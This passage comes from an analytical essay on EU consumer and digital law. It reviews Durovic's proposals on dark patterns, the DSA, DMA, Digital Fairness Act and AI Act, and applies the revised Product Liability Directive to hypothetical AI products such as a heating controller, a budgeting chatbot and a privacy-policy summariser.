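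"Smart" defaults, which Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss, are meant to meet the first objection by predicting what each person wants. Durovic rejects them because a company would need more personal data to make the prediction, and would need consent for that too. Users also could not tell whether the result reflected their interests or the company's.

The CMA's second remedy would make users choose actively, with nothing selected in advance. Durovic replies that a company can still manipulate an active choice through wording, colour or repetition. He is right, but the remedy could still help if it were combined with a rule against unequal buttons.

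His own first proposal is to show people how much money companies make from their data. He compares this to an American programme that sent households letters about their energy use. In Hunt Allcott's 2011 study of 600,000 households, the letters reduced consumption by 2% on average, as much as a price rise of 11% to 20% would. But those letters compared each household with similar neighbours, and recipients could respond by switching off a light. A notice about data revenue would not include such a comparison, and the user might have no alternative service to switch to.

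The sum itself is a problem. Durovic and Lech had already doubted in 2021 that anyone could calculate the value of a person's data. A company can report an average, such as Meta's figure of about $23 per European Facebook user in the last quarter of 2023, but that figure covers all advertising revenue and gives little indication of what one user's data added. A user might also decide that $23 was a fair price for three months of Facebook, and worry less.

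Durovic's second proposal is to use generative AI to simplify privacy policies when they appear. He mentions it briefly and asks who would be responsible if legal action followed. The technical part now looks easy, since current language models can summarise a long policy in seconds, but they cannot make a vague term precise. In 2019 a Paris court ruled against Facebook over policies that used words such as "may" and "for example", because users could not tell what the company was allowed to do with their data. An accurate summary of such a policy would be just as vague. Even users who understand a policy must still either accept it or not use the service.

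### What the platform rules cover

By the time he wrote, the EU had adopted two large laws on online services. One of them, the Digital Services Act (DSA), sets duties for online intermediaries, and its Article 25 prohibits online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their design. Durovic notes that the ban doesn't cover services such as web hosts and domain registrars, but thinks it is probably broad enough because most dark patterns appear on large platforms.

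Durovic does not mention the more important limit, which is that Article 25(2) exempts practices covered by the UCPD or the GDPR. Those two laws govern most designs that push consumers to buy something or consent to the use of their data. His conclusion that the UCPD would continue to deal with most dark patterns is therefore correct, and for a stronger reason than he gives. The fertility apps probably fall outside Article 25 anyway, because an app that only keeps private records is not an online platform, though it would become one if it also hosted a public forum.

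His account of advertising needs more correction. He quotes Article 26 as saying that platforms may not show users advertisements "based on profiling", which sounds like a complete ban. Article 26(3) bans such advertising only if the profiling uses special categories of data, such as data about health or religion. Article 28(2) also bans profiling-based advertisements to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. A platform may still use an adult's shopping history to choose advertisements if it complies with the GDPR. Durovic seems to recognise this when he complains that the DSA leaves many forms of targeting untouched. He also says that the UCPD is not easily applicable to advertising, although its definition of a commercial practice expressly includes advertising.

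### The limit on combining data

Durovic prefers a remedy in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates, such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. As he describes it, gatekeepers must not combine personal data from their main services with data from their other services or from third parties. He favours this duty because a company that cannot use the data gains little from hiding the setting that collects them. He accepts that some will call this paternalistic, but thinks that privacy policies take so long to study that companies cannot compete on privacy.

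The duty is less strict than he suggests. Article 5(2) allows a gatekeeper to combine the data if it gives the user a specific choice and the user consents within the meaning of the GDPR. The duty therefore still depends on consent, whose weaknesses it was supposed to avoid. It also does not bind the fertility apps, which are not gatekeepers, though it restricts what Meta may do with the data it receives from them.

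In November 2023 Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay a monthly fee for a version without ads. In April 2025 the Commission decided that this breached Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, because Meta had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data, and fined it €200 million. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data from January 2026.

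The DMA thus led to another choice screen, the kind of remedy Durovic had doubted, but this one is better than those he describes. People who refuse can keep using the service without paying, and under Article 5(2) a gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose more than once a year. The rule does little about misleading colours or wording, but it does address take-it-or-leave-it terms, the more serious of the two problems he grouped under "defaults".

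### The Digital Fairness Act

Durovic's most general recommendation was to reform the UCPD itself. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Parliament and the Council still have to take positions before it can become law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force, and describes this as a short time to redesign so many interfaces.

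The proposal adopts much of what Durovic wanted on dark patterns. Article 10 would prohibit deceptive or manipulative design by any trader with an online interface, closing the gap that Article 25(2) of the DSA leaves. Article 10 covers designs that are "likely" to deceive or manipulate, so a regulator would not have to prove what the trader knew. The proposal also includes a blacklist. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, it contains ten practices, including fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse.

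In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, written for the technology industry association CCIA, Peters (2026) objects to the duplication. There is some duplication, as Durovic's own reading of the UCPD implies, but Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, points out that dark patterns spread even though existing law often prohibited them. The new law would also allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements across the Union.

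The Commission's Article 5(3) would protect people affected by "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement, in addition to disability, age and credulity. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. The change would address Durovic and Watson's complaint that the law ignored temporary states such as grief. But it would not make every user vulnerable, because everyday situations such as skimming a privacy notice on a crowded train would hardly be grave enough to qualify.

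The Commission was cautious about defaults too. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. Companies would mainly have to let users turn them off. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. Durovic doubted mandatory defaults, but his evidence favours the option the Commission rejected. An authority does not need to know what each user wants if anyone who likes autoplay can turn it on.

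Neither of Durovic's own proposals has made visible progress. The Commission's list of the subjects it regulates does not include revenue from users' data or AI summaries of privacy policies.

Article 12 may be the most important change for the fertility apps, because it would extend the DSA's two bans on profiling for advertisements to traders that are not online platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission left out a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, although its impact assessment had favoured one. Even so, an app like Ovia could no longer use a woman's health data to target advertisements at her. If the ban works like the DSA rule it extends, her consent would make no difference, and the app would have much less reason to confuse her into giving it.

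## AI products, the AI Act and product liability, 2024 to 2026

Durovic gives his general position on AI in *AI and Existing EU Consumer Law* (2024), a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*. He argues that consumer law should be technologically neutral, meaning that the level of protection must be the same whatever technology a trader uses. He also writes that consumer law's requirements "must never be seen as obstacles" to innovation, and that balancing the two remains a challenge.

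Because consumer law is technology-neutral, some questions are easy to answer. If a shop wrongly tells a customer that a phone is waterproof, it has misled her, whether the answer came from a shop assistant or a chatbot on its website. The shop cannot defend itself by arguing that no law mentions chatbots.

When it is unclear what the technology replaces, the principle does not determine which level of protection the law should maintain. Suppose an app examines a photograph of a mole and wrongly tells the user not to worry. If the app replaces a doctor, the old protection is usually a negligence claim, in which the patient has to prove fault. If it replaces a home test kit, the old protection is strict liability.

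Neutrality also allows laws about a single technology. Durovic and Willett wanted code in long-term consumer contracts to pause during a dispute. This rule would make no sense for a paper contract, but it is meant to give the buyer the protection she would have had if a person were enforcing the contract.

Some rules, such as a duty to test every update to a learning system before release, both protect consumers and slow companies down. Durovic's view that protection must always stay level and never obstruct innovation leaves legislators to decide whether such a delay is worthwhile. Deana (2026), in *AI-related opportunities and risks for consumers' rights*, also calls for a balance between safeguards and innovation, after finding critical gaps in how EU consumer, data protection and anti-discrimination law applies to AI.

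### What the AI Act gives a consumer

In 2025 Durovic and Dacoronia published the chapter *Consumer protection in light of the new AI Act*. The Act mostly regulates the companies that make and use AI systems, but a few of its articles give rights to the people affected.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. The authority must take the complaint into account, but unlike the GDPR, the Act does not expressly let the person go to court if the authority does nothing.

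Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the systems in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan applicant whom a bank judges by other people's shopping habits could therefore ask what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The GDPR already gives a similar right over fully automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most where a bank employee has the final say. Applicants may not be able to rely on it until December 2027, when the high-risk rules apply.

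Article 110 adds the Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. An organisation can ask a court to stop an infringement or to order redress for a group of consumers. However, neither the collective procedure nor the Act creates a right to compensation, so the consumers need a right under another law. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act each contain a right to compensation.

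In BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), a reaction to the political agreement on the Act, deputy director general Ursula Pachl welcomed the collective actions but called the overall protection "underwhelming". Pachl mainly objected that virtual assistants and AI toys would escape most of the rules because they were not high-risk. This slightly overstated the gap for toys, since AI that serves as a safety component of a toy is high-risk if the toy needs an outside safety assessment. Pachl wanted authorities to use product safety law, the GDPR and consumer law as "an additional safety net", much as Durovic and Watson had turned to consumer law to fill gaps in the 2021 proposal.

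Martin Ebers asks in *EU Consumer Law and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a chapter in the same handbook as Durovic's, whether the two bodies of law are "two worlds apart". Article 110 of the AI Act only partly connects them on remedies. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung are more sceptical of the Act as a whole, and argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that it leaves critical regulatory tasks to AI providers "without adequate oversight or redress mechanisms".

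### Durovic on AI as a judge

Durovic took part in discussions of AI at three events in Strasbourg in 2025. In January he and Judge Gilberto Felici moderated the seminar recorded in the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April he gave the talk "AI and fundamental rights in digital era: friends or foes?", listed in the programme of the European Court of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). On 24 June he spoke at a Council of Europe conference on the future of the human rights system. The text of his speech, published in the Council of Europe's *The system of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), is about AI in courts and does not deal with consumer law or product liability.

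In the June speech he said that AI could take over repetitive work such as document review, make case law more consistent and help people who cannot afford a lawyer. As evidence that judgments can be predicted, he cited a 2016 study in which software forecast the outcome of the Court's cases with 79% accuracy. The software used the text of the judgments themselves, especially their account of the facts. Because the Court publishes that account together with the result, the figure probably overstates how well the software would predict new cases.

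Durovic also feared that AI would choose the most common outcome and miss the particulars of a case. He and Willett had made a similar point in 2023 about standards such as good faith. He was most concerned that judgments be explained: "A judgment that cannot be explained is a judgment that cannot be accepted." He asked how anyone could appeal if a second AI, built on the same model, reviewed the first one's decision, and concluded that AI should assist judges, not replace them.

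Current language models can generate reasons for a result, so the problem is now whether those reasons actually led to the result. A bank faces the same difficulty when Article 86 requires it to explain a refusal.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Durovic does not appear to have written or spoken specifically about product liability for AI, so any connection between his principles and the revised directive is an inference.

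Member states have until 9 December 2026, when the new rules start, to write the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) into national law. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so a consumer in a country that misses the deadline could not simply sue a manufacturer under it. A court there would, however, have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

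| Issue | 1985 directive | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Unclear if supplied on its own | A product, including when it runs in the cloud |
| Damage to property | Only above €500 | No minimum |
| Psychological harm | Not mentioned | Covered if medically recognised |
| Loss of data | Not mentioned | Covers destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes |
| Time for judging a defect | When the product entered circulation | Can be later, if the manufacturer keeps control |
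| Proof | Victim proves defect, damage and causation | The same, with disclosure and presumptions to help |

The directive covers software but not services as such, and chatbots could be either. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) offers a tentative test based on who is really using the software. A court would look at who chooses it, who decides when to run it, who enters the input and who checks the output. If a consumer does these things, the software is a product. If a hospital uses the software to examine a patient, the hospital provides a service, though the developer can still be liable for the software as a product.

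The mole app is a product under that test, and its user does not have to prove fault, while a patient whose doctor makes the same mistake by eye usually does. The law therefore treats the doctor and the app differently. This is compatible with Durovic's demand that protection should not fall, but less compatible with the idea that protection should not depend on technology.

Information is not a product either. In the *Krone* case of 2021, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it meant minutes, and the EU Court of Justice refused to apply product liability. The European Law Institute would treat an AI system that only displays such advice in the same way. In its view, the manufacturer can be liable if the system generates the advice, because the system's own functioning has then caused the injury. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled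 on this distinction.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The user does not have to find the faulty line of code. For AI that learns, a court must consider the effect of the learning, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because a product became dangerous after the sale. While the manufacturer controls the software, it is responsible for bad updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It is not responsible if the owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer supplied.

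The manufacturer usually has the records that would prove a defect. Under Article 9, a victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help victims obtain compensation, but the postponement of the high-risk rules delays that benefit.

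In more complex cases, where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, Article 10(4) lets a court presume a defect, causation or both once the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product, though member states may restrict this defence.

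The directive's largest limitation is the kind of damage it covers. The European Law Institute notes that discrimination, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities often cause no compensable loss. Durovic has written most about these harms. The directive would cover some of them if they made people ill. In the United States, a Los Angeles jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable to a user for the defective or negligent design of their platforms. In a similar EU case, the claimant would need a medically recognised condition, and the court would have to decide whether a social media feed was a product or part of a service.

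The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. National law still governs fault-based claims, including which losses victims can recover.

### A burst pipe

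A woman buys an AI heating controller that learns when she is usually at home. During a cold week, it wrongly classifies her as away and turns off the heating. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing €400 of damage to her floor.

The 1985 directive would not have helped her, because the damage is below €500. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled against France for allowing smaller claims under its version of the law. Under the revised directive she has a good claim against the manufacturer. The controller is a product, and the floor is property that she does not use exclusively for work. Turning off the heat in an occupied house during a frost may well be an obvious malfunction, and the court would then presume a defect. Burst pipes are a typical result of such a defect, so the court would also presume causation. The manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that the controller learned this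 behaviour in her home.

If the manufacturer supplied the controller to a shop in November 2026, the old law applies even if the consumer bought it in 2027. A later software update could bring the controller under the new law, but only if it substantially modified the product.

Product liability covers the floor but not the controller. She has a contract claim against the shop for the controller, which the shop must first repair or replace. If her only loss were high heating bills because the controller ran all night, she would have no product liability claim, since that loss is purely financial.

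### Bad advice about savings

A man pays €5 a month for a budgeting chatbot. He asks whether he can cash in a savings plan early, and the chatbot replies that there is no charge. He cashes in the plan and loses €2,000 to an early withdrawal fee.

The chatbot is probably a product, since the user chose it and typed the question, and its answer is more than information that somebody else wrote. Even if the answer makes the chatbot defective, his claim fails because he has lost only money. The European Law Institute gives flawed investment software as an example of the same exclusion.

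The consumer has a better claim in contract. The Digital Content Directive requires the service to perform as a consumer may reasonably expect, and with a continuing subscription the company has to prove that it did. The directive's remedies are correction, a price reduction or an end to the contract, which do little to make up a €2,000 loss when the subscription costs €5. To recover the rest, he needs damages under national law, and the conditions for those vary by country. The company will point to its warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. A court could disregard a term that unfairly excluded liability, but the warning might lower what he could reasonably expect.

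Unfair practices law would help if the company had advertised the chatbot as reliable on charges like this one. It would help more if the bank that sold the savings plan ran the chatbot, since an independent budgeting company could reply that it was not selling the plan. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The Court of Justice held that a single wrong answer to a single customer could be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional.

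If these grounds fail, he may have a negligence claim, depending on the country. French law generally compensates purely financial loss caused by fault, whereas German tort law generally does not. The AI Liability Directive might have made it easier to prove what caused the loss, but would not have changed which losses can be compensated.

### A wrong summary of a privacy policy

The answer to Durovic's 2024 question, who would be responsible for an AI-simplified privacy policy, depends largely on who supplied the summary.

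Suppose a fertility app shows its users an AI-written summary stating that the app does not share health data with advertisers, although the full policy says that it does. A user reads the summary and agrees. The app company is responsible for what it shows her, even if it bought the AI tool from another firm. Her consent to the data sharing is invalid because it was not informed. The GDPR entitles her to compensation if she can prove damage, which may include distress.

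The summary is also likely to be a misleading practice under the UCPD. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen the tool carefully. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader took professional care. But product liability would not cover the disclosure of her data, because the directive protects data only against destruction and corruption. She could claim under the directive only if the disclosure caused a medically recognised illness and she could show that a software defect was responsible.

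Suppose instead that the app shows only its full policy, which is accurate and clear, and the user pastes it into a free AI assistant that makes the same mistake. The app company has not misled anyone, and her consent may well be valid. She has no obvious GDPR claim against the assistant's maker for the sharing, because the maker did not share her health data with advertisers. She may have a contract claim under the Digital Content Directive if she provided personal data in exchange for the assistant. But she paid no price that a court could reduce, and ending the contract would not undo the sharing of her health data. If national law does not award damages for her loss and the maker never advertised its summaries as reliable, nobody is liable to her.
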